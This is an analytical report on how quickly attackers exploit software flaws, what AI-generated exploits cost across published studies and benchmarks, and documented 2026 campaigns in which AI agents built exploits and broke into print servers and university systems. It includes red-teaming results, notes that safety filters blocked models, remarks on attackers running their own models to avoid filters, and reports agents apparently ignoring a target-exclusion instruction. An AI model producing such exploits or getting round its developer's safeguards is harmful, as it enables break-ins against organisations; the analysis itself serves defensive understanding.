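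In *Certifying Ghosts*, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) defends the claim that time to exploitation has collapsed, using a second dataset, the EU's vulnerability database. The median time from publication to listing fell from 202 days for flaws published in 2021 to 24 days for 2022 and 5 days for 2023. But as Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges, 99.8% of the 1,632 records also appear in CISA's catalogue, so the two datasets are nearly the same apart from how they date entries. As in Zero Day Clock's data, the newer flaws have also had less time to attract late attacks.

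Better detection can also lower the figures. If attackers start using a flaw 40 days before the patch, but nobody notices until ten days after it, researchers record an n-day with a value of +10. If investigators later find the earlier attacks, the flaw becomes a zero-day with a value of −40, and the mean of a sample of ten falls by five days. In the 2025 attacks on Oracle's E-Business Suite, for example, victims received extortion emails in September, and Mandiant then found evidence of exploitation from August. Mandiant had warned in an early study in its series, published on Google Cloud's site, that some attacks probably began before anyone recorded them. Investigators find more of these early attacks as they improve, and nobody knows how much of the fall in the figures this explains.

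A fairer measure would be the number of flaws attackers use within a fixed time of publication, such as 31 days, because every flaw more than a month old has had the same chance to be counted. About 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 reached VulnCheck's catalogue within 31 days, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. The latest number may still grow as evidence surfaces, but there is no surge so far.

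VulnCheck's breakdown by age gives some support for a smaller acceleration. The company found 75 flaws with first evidence of exploitation between 1 and 31 days after publication in the first half of 2026, almost as many as the 80 in all of 2025. The share exploited on or before publication fell in the same period, whereas Mandiant's series would suggest a rise. Part of the drop in VulnCheck's median, from 120 days to 80, may reflect a larger supply of new flaws. The number of new CVE records rose 45% from the previous six months, and when more of the available flaws are new, attackers will exploit more new ones even if they work no faster.

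Zero Day Clock's percentages imply that the number of flaws exploited on or before the day they were published rose from about 52 in 2018 to 261 in 2025. Short follow-up can't explain that increase, although better tracking may explain much of it. Attackers probably do use new flaws sooner than they did in 2018, but a fall from years to hours is not a credible measure of how much sooner. Mayoral-Vilches also points out that most of the decline came between 2018 and 2023, before AI agents could do this work in practice.

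### What share of vulnerabilities do attackers use?

All these averages exclude the great majority of vulnerabilities, which attackers never exploit. AlgeriaTech overlooks this when it reports that attackers exploit 28.3% of all disclosed vulnerabilities within 24 hours. That percentage is plausible only as a share of exploited vulnerabilities. If it applied to all disclosed vulnerabilities, attackers would exploit thousands of new flaws within a day of disclosure each year, but VulnCheck added only 884 flaws of any age to its catalogue in 2025.

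Estimates of the share of vulnerabilities that are exploited range from below 1% to about 6%. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) cites 2.6% from Kenna Security for 2019 and about 6% from the Cyentia Institute. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* found signs of exploitation for 3.7% of the vulnerabilities published since 2017. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's data imply about 0.9% of all CVE records. In VulnCheck's data, there were 2.7 newly exploited flaws for every 100 new CVE records in the second half of 2023 and 1.4 in the first half of 2026. The exploited flaws include older ones, so this ratio isn't the share of 2026's vulnerabilities that attackers will eventually use.

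*Vulnerability Abundance* attributes the decline to growth in the number of published vulnerabilities, since the number that attackers use has changed much less. VulnCheck's latest data fit this explanation. Newly exploited flaws rose by 10% from one half-year to the next, while CVE records rose by 45%. Finding more flaws does not by itself give attackers a reason to use them.

Rapid7 reports the opposite trend. It counted 7 newly exploited vulnerabilities with CVSS scores of 7 to 10 in 2022 and 146 in 2025, an increase from less than 0.1% of disclosures to 0.8%. The 2022 figure looks far too low. *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024) counted 97 zero-days that year, over 50% more than the year before, which implies roughly 60 in 2022. Rapid7's twentyfold increase probably reflects better records or a change in what it counted more than a change in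 attackers' behaviour.

Counts of exploited flaws differ between catalogues, even for the same six months. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) lists 239 for the first half of 2026 and gives CISA's number as 82, while VulnCheck lists 495. Of the 61 flaws that attackers used against VulnCheck's decoy machines, CISA had listed only 12. An organisation that patches only what CISA lists will miss many flaws that attackers are using.

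An available exploit does not guarantee attacks. The Cyentia Institute found exploit code for 6.5% of vulnerabilities, but only 1.3% had both exploit code and signs of real attacks. Attackers had apparently ignored four out of five flaws with exploit code. Mandiant similarly found that, for 2023, 72% of flaws with at least one public exploit or proof of concept had no known exploitation.

One reason some flaws are exploited later than others is that they are harder to attack. Help Net Security compares two flaws from 2023 with public exploits. Attackers soon used the one in WooCommerce Payments, a plugin for online shops, because it was simple enough for automated campaigns. The one in Fortinet's firewall software took them much longer, despite immediate publicity, because an attack had to get past several layers of protection. Cheap AI labour could reduce this kind of delay, but it would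 make less difference for a flaw in a product that few organisations use or that gives an intruder nothing of value.

Mayoral-Vilches argues that EPSS, a score that estimates the probability that a flaw will be exploited, fails to predict which flaws attackers will choose. Of the flaws that reached the catalogue within a day of publication, 42% had an EPSS score below 10%, and flaws with higher scores tended to enter it later. These findings suggest that EPSS is poor at predicting how soon attacks will start. But because every flaw in the sample was eventually exploited, the findings can't show whether EPSS separates the small share of flaws that are exploited from the rest, which is the main reason to use it.

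### Old vulnerabilities

Attackers also turn to flaws that have been public for years. In 2025, 320 of the 884 flaws in VulnCheck's data, or 36%, were more than a year old when evidence of exploitation first appeared, and 111 were more than four years old. In the first half of 2026, 148 of 495, or 30%, were more than a year old, including 55 that were more than four years old. Some of these flaws may have been exploited for years before anyone noticed. The figures also exclude continuing attacks on flaws already in the data, which Verizon found to be common.

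Cheaper exploits could lead to more of these late attacks, since a flaw that nobody thought worth exploiting in 2021 may still be unpatched on thousands of machines. The usual time-to-exploit averages would barely show the change. If attackers used AI to exploit hundreds of five-year-old flaws, VulnCheck's median would rise, and exploitation would seem to have slowed.

### How many breaches begin with a vulnerability?

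Exploiting vulnerabilities is now the most common way into networks in both of the best-known annual reports. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) puts its share of breaches at 31%, up from the 20% that Infosecurity Magazine gives for the previous year. Exploitation overtook stolen credentials for the first time in the report's 19 years. In M-Trends 2026, exploits were the entry point in 32% of the intrusions for which Mandiant could identify one, compared with 11% for voice phishing.

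The two percentages are close, but the trends differ. Exploits are new to the top of Verizon's list but have led Mandiant's for six years in a row. Mandiant investigates targeted attacks, while Verizon combines data from many contributors. Exploits' share can also rise because other methods become less common. Both figures include zero-days, so neither measures the share of breaches that faster patching would have prevented. The three vulnerabilities Mandiant encountered most often in 2025, in products from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, were all first exploited as zero-days.

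Verizon's press release states that AI is "accelerating attacks from months to hours". But CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that Verizon's researchers attributed the rise in exploitation more to organisations' growing inability to keep up with patching than to attackers' use of AI, though they expected new models to make the problem worse. Verizon's patching data are consistent with that explanation, since organisations fully fixed a smaller share of known exploited flaws in 2025 than in 2024. However, the two changes could have happened together without one causing the other.

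In its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), Mandiant similarly does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI". Attackers used AI to research targets, carry out deception and write malware, but Mandiant attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures.

Neither judgement covers the attacks that AI systems carried out in 2026. Verizon's data covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, and Mandiant's covers January to December 2025. Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability exploitation now primary origin of data breaches* notes that Verizon gathered its data before Anthropic released Claude Mythos.

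## What does it cost to produce a working exploit with AI?

In published tests, the computing cost of a working exploit ranged from a few cents to about $2,000. The cheapest exploits were for small open-source packages, and the most expensive were for browsers and operating systems, which have strong defences. The figures also differ because some testers leave out the cost of failed attempts, and some count an exploit as working even if it only triggers the flaw on a test copy. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-4 exploited 87% of the known vulnerabilities in one small test in 2024, while GPT-3.5 and open-source models exploited none.

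### Cost per attempt, per success and per usable attack

Most of these tests use AI agents, which are models that can run programs, look at the results and try again. An attempt costs whatever the model's developer charges for the text the model reads and writes. An attacker also pays for the attempts that fail, so

cost per success = average cost per attempt ÷ success rate.

If an attempt costs $3 and 20% of attempts succeed, an attacker needs five attempts on average and pays $15 per success.

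A usable attack costs more, because the exploit has to work on the victim's version of the software with the normal defences switched on. Suppose adapting a $15 exploit to a real target costs another $10 per attempt and works one time in three. Each usable exploit then costs 3 × ($15 + $10) = $75 on average, not including the cost of reaching each victim.

The formula requires the average cost of all attempts. Researchers often report the median, or the average for successful attempts only, and these are usually lower. In *MobileCybench* (2026), for example, five agents made 500 attempts to find and exploit flaws in mobile apps. The median cost was $10.95 per attempt, but the average was $13.95 ($6,973 in total).

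The price of a single successful run can be even more misleading. When Anthropic used Mythos Preview to search the operating system OpenBSD for flaws, the run that found the most serious one cost less than $50. But Anthropic could not know in advance which run would succeed, and it paid just under $20,000 for about a thousand runs.

### Open-source software: a few dollars

Quantro Security, which sells AI tools for managing security risks, gave its agents 3,029 published vulnerabilities. Its press release, *The $3 Exploit* (2026), reports working exploits for 2,183 of them (72%), at a median computing cost of $2.83 and a median time of 11 minutes. The release doesn't name the underlying model.

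Quantro's system built a vulnerable copy of the software, ran the exploit and looked for a sign, chosen in advance, that it had worked. Callahan (2026), in an article also titled *The $3 Exploit*, explains that the exploit had to fail against the patched version and that harmless input had to not produce that sign. These checks make false successes less likely. Analysts at another company, Loginsoft, verified 998 of the results, but Loginsoft was not an outside reviewer because it was Quantro's partner in the study and supplied vulnerability data for it.

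The $2.83 appears to cover only the successes. If the 846 failures cost as much on average, the cost per success, including failures, was about $3.90. If each failure cost ten times as much, perhaps because the agents kept trying until they reached a limit, it would be about $14. Both figures are low, but the sample was favourable because Quantro used mostly open-source software that it could run in containers, which are packages holding a program and everything it needs. Many commercial products, such as VPN gateways, are much harder to copy this way, so an attacker should expect to pay more for exploits for those.

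A university group arrived at a similar price. *CVE-Genie* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides the work among several agents. An earlier version of the paper, *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025), reports that the system reproduced 428 of 841 vulnerabilities (51%). The flaws came from 267 projects, and a reproduction counted as a success if the exploit passed an automatic check. *FORGE* (2026), a paper on a competing system, puts CVE-Genie's cost at $2.77 per CVE. If that average includes the failures, each success cost about $5.40.

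Many of CVE-Genie's failures had little to do with how hard the flaws were to exploit. In 110 cases the system could not set up the vulnerable software, and in 198 it ran out of time or money. A bigger budget might have raised the success rate but would also have raised the average cost. Dividing the work also mattered, since the o3 model working alone reproduced no vulnerabilities.

For very small programs, the cost falls to cents. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports an average cost of $0.084 for each package its system exploited. Node.js runs JavaScript programs on servers, and many of its packages are short enough for a model to read in full.

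Reproducing a flaw can be cheap, even in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agents in *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) cost $4.00 to $4.70 per case on average, including failures. But reproduction only shows that the flaw exists, for example by crashing the machine, and taking control of the machine costs far more.

### Browsers and operating systems: hundreds to thousands of dollars

In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) narrowed 10,301 published flaws in the Linux kernel, which Android phones use, to 152 that seemed to affect Android. They gave the public fixes for those flaws to GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. It reproduced 38 of the flaws from an ordinary app and turned 17 into exploits that gave the app full control of the device. A separate program tested each exploit on a fresh virtual phone with the normal defences on.

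The median successful exploit cost $321 and took 14.3 hours of agent time. The 17 successes cost $6,488 in total, of which $154 went to reproducing the flaws and the rest, more than 97%, to turning them into working exploits. The 21 failures cost another $20,692. With screening included, the total was $28,770, or $1,692 per working exploit, more than five times the median. Shehada and Qian stopped each attempt at $1,250, and 16 of the 21 failures reached that limit, so some might have succeeded with more money.

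The model was probably not just copying existing exploits. Ten of the 17 flaws it exploited had no earlier public exploit, and the agents could not search the web. Still, it succeeded with seven of the ten flaws that had a public exploit and only ten of the 28 without one. Flaws with public exploits may be easier to exploit, or the model may have learned something about them in training.

OpenAI reports a similar cost for a job that also included finding the flaws. In OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, agents searched the Linux kernel for vulnerabilities, confirmed them, built exploits and drafted patches. *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) reports that the agents reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities and developed working exploits for 948. Each exploit lets someone with an ordinary account take full control of the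 machine. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) puts the computing cost of the whole run at $1.2 million, or about $1,280 per exploited vulnerability. That price includes the patches, which an attacker wouldn't need, but OpenAI used a specialised model that it has not released.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), whose team included researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, is the most detailed comparison of models. It collects 898 real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Each agent received the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and had two hours to run unauthorised code. The standard defences were off in the main test.

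Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times and GPT-5.5 120 times. Wang and colleagues give no costs for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per attempt, or $259 per success. The Chinese model GLM-5.1 cost only $6.39 per attempt, but it succeeded just four times, so each success cost about $1,430, more than five times as much as with GPT-5.5.

Two other results from the test would change the price for a real attacker. GPT-5.5 broke in 210 times, but the researchers did not count 90 of those because it used a different flaw from the one it had been given. An attacker who only wants to get in would count all 210, at about $148 each. But when the researchers repeated the successful tasks with standard defences switched on, GPT-5.5's total fell from 120 to 21 and Mythos Preview's fell from 157 to 45. Dividing GPT-5.5's original spending by 21 gives almost $1,480 per exploit, even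 without the cost of the repeat runs.

Attackers can also try again. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026) calls exploit development "the ideal case" for automation because an agent can test each idea quickly and accurately by itself. Attackers who spend more can therefore test more ideas. In *ExploitGym*, the researchers extended the time limit to six hours. Mythos Preview was still finding new exploits well after two hours, whereas the older Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes.

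Repeated attempts bring diminishing returns, however. *CyberBinGym* (2026) tests whether agents can build an exploit from a patch in compiled form, without the source code. OpenAI's coding agent Codex tried 20 tasks three times each. With one attempt per task, it exploited 11.7% of the tasks on average, at $35.53 per attempt, or $304 per success. With three attempts, it exploited 25%. That figure would have been about 31% if the attempts had been independent, but an agent that fails a task once will often fail it again. The cost per exploited task rose to $426, or about $380 if the attacker stops trying each task after the first success.

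The table compares the main results. Where a source doesn't give the cost per success, the last column is a calculation from its figures.

| Source | Model | Starting point | What counted as success | Cost per success, including failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantro Security | Not named | Published flaws, mostly in open-source software | A sign, chosen in advance, that the exploit worked | About $3.90 if failures cost as much as successes |
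| Ullah and colleagues | Several cooperating agents | Published flaws | An exploit that passed an automatic check | About $5.40 if the average includes failures |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | A known flaw and an input that triggers it | Running forbidden code through that flaw, defences off | $259 |
| *CyberBinGym* | Codex | A compiled patch | A working exploit | $304 |
| OpenAI | Unreleased model | The Linux kernel, with no flaw given | Full control from an ordinary account | About $1,280 |
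| Shehada and Qian | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public Linux fixes | Full control of Android from an ordinary app, defences on | $1,692 |

The highest cost comes from a widely reported test on Firefox. Anthropic and Mozilla spent about $4,000 on hundreds of runs and got two working exploits, or about $2,000 each, according to *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026).

### How fast the cost is falling

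*ExploitGym* tested two successive OpenAI models on the same tasks. GPT-5.4 cost about $423 per success and GPT-5.5 $259, or 39% less, although GPT-5.5 cost more per attempt on average. OpenAI states that the later GPT-5.6 Sol performs about as well as Mythos Preview on another exploit benchmark while producing only a third as much text. Developers charge by the amount of text, so that should also reduce costs.

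Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports a much steeper drop. Xint, which sells AI security testing, asked seven generally available models to find one critical flaw in V8. A model found it for $43 in July 2026, and another success in September cost $4.24 and took 13 minutes. An earlier model had run for 25 hours and cost $350 without finding it. These figures cover finding the flaw, not exploiting it, and because the test used only one flaw, a lucky run could account for much of the difference. The results therefore don't establish how quickly exploits in general are getting cheaper.

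### What attackers pay for besides computing

None of these prices includes the wages of the people who built the systems, which may be the larger expense for someone who wants only one exploit. An attacker who wants hundreds can spread that expense over all of them.

Adapting a finished exploit to other versions of the software is cheap. Shehada and Qian asked the agent to adapt all 17 exploits to a newer build of the same kernel version and to a neighbouring version. All 34 attempts succeeded, at a median cost of $12 for the newer build and $33 for the neighbouring version. On real Pixel phones, 12 of 14 trials succeeded. Most of the exploits were also reliable. Each was tested from ten fresh starts, and the median success rate was 90%. Two remained unreliable, and the agent spent $305 trying to improve one that still worked only 30% of the time.

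Their exploits still aren't a complete attack, because they start from an app already on the phone. The attacker would have to persuade the owner to install it, or find another way in. The attacker would have plenty of time to do so, because among the flaws Google fixed on the tested phones during the study, the fix reached the phones a median of 181 days after it became public in Linux.

Access to a capable model can be another obstacle. *ExploitGym* tested models with their safety filters off, under special permission. With OpenAI's standard filters back on, GPT-5.5 produced no exploits, and the filters stopped 88% of attempts before the agent took any action. A criminal would try to disguise the request, but these tests used the study's normal instructions. Attackers who can't get past the filters have to use less capable models, which may cost them more per success.

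### Comparison with human labour

Direct comparisons with human experts are scarce. The software company MindStudio describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.5 solved a reverse-engineering problem in ten minutes for $1.73, while an expert took about 12 hours. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, the expert's time would cost about $1,200, or roughly 700 times as much. Reverse engineering, which means working out how a compiled program functions, is only one part of developing an exploit.

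Quantro estimates that a skilled researcher needs days or weeks to produce a complete exploit. A 40-hour week at the same wage costs $4,000. That is about a thousand times the cost of an exploit in Quantro's study, but only 2.4 times the cost of one in Shehada and Qian's. The second ratio is probably too low, since an Android kernel exploit may well take a specialist more than a week, and specialists sometimes fail too. Even so, AI seems to have reduced costs most for the easier flaws.

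### Why exploits still sell for millions

Exploits sell for thousands of times more than any of these costs. In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, Vlcek reports that brokers pay up to $9 million for a set of exploits that takes over a modern smartphone without any action by its owner. Exploits for Chrome and Safari sell for $3 million. Vlcek, whose company AISLE sells AI tools for finding and fixing flaws, asks why buyers pay so much if finding a flaw costs pennies.

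Part of the answer is that the buyers pay for more than labour. *What Is a Bug Worth?*, an anonymous guide based on a talk by the exploit developer Mark Dowd, explains that the price depends on who is buying, what else they could use and how long someone can keep the exploit working. A government that wants to spy on a few phones needs a flaw that the vendor doesn't know about and an exploit that won't crash a phone and alert its owner. The exploit loses much of its value once the vendor patches the flaw.

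An exploit for an n-day isn't exclusive in this way, because the vendor has already announced the flaw and anyone with a model can build another. Shehada and Qian's exploits use public flaws and need an app on the phone, while the $9 million buys an exploit that uses secret flaws and works remotely. The difference between their $1,692 and the $9 million therefore doesn't show that AI has cut the cost by a factor of 5,000.

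The high prices suggest that AI had not yet made the best exploits plentiful when Vlcek wrote. But they are weak evidence of what an exploit costs to produce, since a seller with few competitors can charge far more than that. OpenAI's audit found hundreds of unknown Linux flaws at about $1,280 each, which suggests that some of the parts of expensive attacks are becoming cheap to make.

Smart contracts are blockchain programs that hold and transfer money, so researchers can directly compare the cost of attacking them with the amount an attacker could steal. Anthropic describes a simulation in which GPT-5 examined 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. It found exploits for two of them, worth a total of $3,694, at a computing cost of $3,476. That would leave an attacker $218 before other expenses.

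### Do risk scores miss the flaws that AI can exploit?

Quantro also checked how current risk measures rate the 2,183 flaws that its agents exploited. EPSS predicted a chance of exploitation below 25% for 73% of them, and 89% were not in CISA's KEV catalogue. Quantro concludes that organisations are ignoring the flaws that AI exploits most easily.

Those percentages are less surprising than they look, because most vulnerabilities have low scores and almost none are in the catalogue. About 11% of the flaws that Quantro exploited were in the KEV catalogue, compared with about 0.5% of all CVE records. 27% had an EPSS score of at least 0.25, whereas FIRST estimates that only about 7% of this year's disclosures are in the catalogue or score above 0.10. The flaws that Quantro exploited were therefore rated much riskier than average. To show that the scores miss what AI can exploit, Quantro would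 have to compare these flaws' scores with those of the 846 flaws its agents failed to exploit, and its press release doesn't include that comparison.

EPSS also predicts only whether attackers will use a flaw, so a low score can be right even for a flaw that costs $3 to exploit. In the Cyentia Institute's data, attackers had ignored about four out of five flaws with available exploit code. But the difficulty of writing an exploit no longer offers much protection against many of the open-source flaws in Quantro's sample, so an organisation that leaves them unpatched is relying on attackers having no reason to use them.

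## Are attackers already using AI against unpatched systems?

Attackers are already using AI against unpatched systems. In the best-documented case of 2026, an attacker used AI agents to build exploits for two flaws the vendor had patched four days earlier, and broke into at least 440 print servers in 48 countries. Google found another attacker's software for turning new patches into exploits automatically, and Amazon found a third attacker whose agents had discovered an unpatched flaw. These cases show that AI works in real attacks, but nobody knows what share of attacks depends on it.

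### The PaperCut campaign

The maker of PaperCut, software that organisations use to manage printing, issued emergency patches on Thursday 27 August 2026 for flaws that attackers were already exploiting, according to SC Media. On Monday 31 August, an attacker who probably speaks Russian began using AI to develop exploits for the same flaws. GreyNoise, the security company that published *Agents Gone Wild*, had been tracking this attacker's server since early July, when it was used to attack network devices from several manufacturers.

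The agents used a DeepSeek model through OpenAI's coding tool Codex. They started from an empty workspace, tested their exploits in the attacker's lab and broke into the first real victim's server just under four hours later. Hundreds of agents then took part in the attacks, at one point breaking into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The 440 servers belonged to 395 organisations. Almost half were in education, which GreyNoise attributes mainly to PaperCut's customer base.

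A second company, Blackpoint Cyber, found the same campaign while investigating an attack on a PaperCut server. Its report, *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, is based on files the attacker had left in an open directory. The files show that the project compared the patched and unpatched versions of the software and also searched for published research. Other researchers had already used language models to build working exploits within a day of disclosure, so the agents may have had some help. The four hours therefore don't show how long the agents would have needed with only the patch.

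Those four hours were also a small part of the time-to-exploit, since the campaign's first victim came four days after the patch. Starting on the day of the patch would have saved the attacker four days, compared with the few hours a faster model could have saved.

On 1 September the attacker's software processed 517 targets, and a summary from the same day lists 291 failures. In 60 of these, the exploit ran but the next step failed. The software sorted failures by cause and could retry targets up to 100 times, while the agents corrected the code. Blackpoint Cyber concludes that AI mainly reduced the human effort involved, since the techniques were familiar. A person still supervised the work, and the files record the user interrupting a long scan.

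GreyNoise believes that the agents also ignored an instruction. The attacker kept a list of countries to avoid, yet 20 of the 440 servers were in those countries. But Blackpoint's files show that the attacker changed the list during the campaign. The attacker later told the agents to keep Brazil, South Africa, Nigeria and Zimbabwe out of new target lists. Those four countries account for 16 of the 20 servers, so some of the attacks may have come before the ban.

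The attacker collected passwords or other credentials from 280 servers, but gained full control of the wider network in only 12 cases. The attacker's aim is unknown. The software tried to keep access to each server, which would suit someone who planned to return or sell the access.

### Google's exploit_agent report

The PaperCut attacker picked out one pair of flaws, but Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes an attacker who had automated that choice as well. According to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026), the group found software called exploit_agent on a server that the attacker had left open to the internet. The software continuously compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch. When it identified a likely flaw, it wrote an exploit and ran it without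 waiting for approval. Two months earlier, the group had reported that it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack system in use.

The software could use several models, including some that ran on the attacker's own machines. Developers' safety filters and account bans offer little protection against models that attackers run themselves.

The attacker seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The server also held data stolen from victims, but this doesn't prove that the automatic exploits succeeded, because the server contained scripts for guessing passwords too. Riley gives no number of victims, success rate or time from patch to exploit, so the case shows that someone built and used such a system, but not how well it worked.

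Google's analysts think attackers may find it more efficient to use language models on n-days than on zero-days, because a patch limits how much code the model has to examine.

### Amazon's report on the Cairn framework

In Amazon's case, which involves a zero-day, the attacker used Cairn, an open-source framework for penetration testing (hacking that organisations commission to test their own defences). On 10 September, Amazon found the attacker's Cairn server open to the internet, with a full record of prompts and results. Constantin (2026) explains in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* that the attacker gave AI agents a list of university servers in East Asia and told them to gain control, leaving the agents to choose the steps. Amazon links the attacker to China with moderate confidence, based on the language of the prompts, the server's time zone and the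 choice of targets.

Most of the 48-hour campaign failed. The agents spent about 16 hours on one university's database without success, and even tried Log4Shell, a flaw from 2021 (Greig, 2026, *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*). On another server, they tested more than 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords, and none worked. The next target ran MONAI Label, an open-source tool for labelling medical images. Within about 11 minutes of starting to map the application, the agents had found a previously unknown flaw and used it to write files to the server.

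Reed (2026) points out in *SecBlog Weekly 013* that the 11 minutes don't include gaining full control, which happened in a later session. The figure also leaves out failed attempts, just as the price of a single successful run leaves out the runs that found nothing. Two days of work produced one confirmed break-in and probably a second. Amazon inferred that the attacker had used the same flaw at another university, according to *China-linked actor's AI agents on Cairn exploited a MONAI Label zero-day* (Bureau of AI, 2026).

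Amazon has high confidence that the flaw was new, because it found no earlier advisory, fix or mention. *Cairn AI agents found a MONAI Label zero-day on their own* (Ferris, 2026) dates the patch to 18 November, while Bureau of AI says the fix is due in the next release. On either account, the universities had no patch to install in September.

### Would faster patching have helped?

The table adds a fourth case, from May 2026. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first zero-day exploit that the company believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google's discovery may have prevented this.

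| Case | When the patch came out | Time the AI needed | Known victims | Could faster patching have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperCut | Four days before the AI campaign | Under 4 hours to the first victim | 440 servers | Yes, if installed within days |
| exploit_agent | Before each exploit, by design | Not reported | Not reported | Yes, but nobody has reported how soon the exploits followed |
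| MONAI Label | At least ten weeks after the attack | 11 minutes to writing files | One server, probably a second | No |
| Google's May case | No patch when the attacker had the exploit | Not reported | Possibly none | No |

PaperCut's customers had four days to patch, two of which fell on a weekend. In Verizon's data, most known exploited flaws stayed open for longer than that. An organisation that patched later in September would also have had to look for intruders, because the attackers tried to create their own administrator accounts, which a patch doesn't remove. Even immediate patching would have been too late for any customer the attackers had reached before 27 August.

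Other measures work whether or not a flaw has a patch. For example, agents that searched the public internet for targets could not have reached a print server or labelling tool that wasn't exposed there.

### How common are such attacks?

Investigators have unusually good evidence on the three main cases because each attacker left a server open. When Anthropic reported in 2025 that AI had carried out most of an espionage campaign, one critic wanted to see the logs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. Another sceptic, Bob Rudis, worked at GreyNoise, which documented the PaperCut campaign in detail a year later. But attackers who protect their servers don't leave this kind of evidence, so the known attackers are probably a small and careless minority.

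US agencies have seen more cases but have not published a count. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) mentions "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes campaigns around the world since at least October ("super intelligence" is the bureau's term for AI). ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) notes that the bureau names no victims and that people still choose the targets.

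The closest thing to a measurement comes from Shadowserver, a non-profit that scans the internet for security problems. Its *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) found about 4,200 exposed copies of AI attack frameworks on 23 November. Many may belong to security teams testing their own networks. Between 9 and 23 November, Shadowserver's decoy machines received traffic from just over 80 addresses running these frameworks, equal to about 2% of the exposed copies. The true share in criminal use could be much higher, since attackers can send their traffic through other addresses or choose targets that aren't decoys.

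Any count also depends on what qualifies as an AI attack. Palo Alto Networks' research group, Unit 42, investigated a Chinese-speaking attacker whose AI agent found targets and started attacks by itself. The attacker used seven vulnerabilities, but the confirmed break-ins were manual. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, Google's chief analyst John Hultquist assumes that every attacker now uses AI in some way. If he is right, the share of attacks involving AI is no longer informative. A more useful measure is how many break-ins would have happened later, or not at all, without AI.

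### Has AI caused the rise in exploitation?

Verizon's data end in October 2025, before any of these cases, and already show exploitation increasing. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes a steeper rise. Attackers entered through third-party software in 2.9% of the cases it studied from the first half of 2025 and 44.5% from the second half, mostly by using known flaws. Google Cloud suggests that attackers were choosing faster and more automated methods. But attacks can be automated without AI, as WannaCry was in 2017, and a few easily exploited flaws could have caused much of the sudden jump.

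Fast exploitation doesn't prove that attackers used AI either. Attackers began exploiting React2Shell, a flaw in a popular web technology, within hours of its disclosure in December 2025. Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, attributes the attacks to groups linked to China and doesn't mention AI. GreyNoise's *Swarming Against Citrix 0-Day Exploitation* describes a September 2026 attempt to exploit an undisclosed flaw and likewise doesn't attribute any role to AI.

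More published flaws, more exposed devices and slower patching could each explain the rise. A simple formula shows why the total number of break-ins can't settle the matter:

break-ins = published flaws × exploited share × vulnerable systems per exploited flaw × share of those systems that attackers break into.

Suppose there are 1,000 published flaws and attackers use 2% of them. Each of those 20 flaws affects 500 unpatched, reachable systems, and attackers break into 10% of those systems, for a total of 1,000 break-ins. A rise to 1,500 break-ins could have any of four causes: 1,500 published flaws, 750 vulnerable systems per exploited flaw, attackers using 3% of flaws, or attackers breaking into 15% of vulnerable systems. More exposed devices and slower patching both increase the number of vulnerable systems. Cheaper exploits would mainly increase the share of flaws that attackers use and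 the share of vulnerable systems they break into.

In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck's count of newly exploited flaws grew much more slowly than the number of CVE records. Exploits becoming easier to build would, alone, have had the opposite effect. But if researchers are using AI to find many minor flaws, the share of flaws that are exploited can fall even while attackers become more capable. A better test would compare how soon attackers exploit similar flaws with and without public exploit code. If AI is making exploits easier to build, attackers should exploit flaws without public code almost as soon as those with it.

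Researchers could test whether exposed devices explain the rise by using internet scans to calculate break-ins per thousand reachable devices. They would need to count attacks that use no software flaw separately. Moses describes a Russian state-sponsored group that by late 2025 was exploiting fewer vulnerabilities and had shifted towards devices that their owners had apparently misconfigured. AI-assisted attackers also target such equipment, and one used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries.

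Decoy machines could help isolate the effect of slower patching, because attacks on them don't depend on how quickly real organisations install updates. If break-ins at real organisations rose while attacks on a fixed set of decoys stayed level, slower patching would be a likely cause. If attacks on the decoys rose too, attackers would be more active, though not necessarily because of AI.

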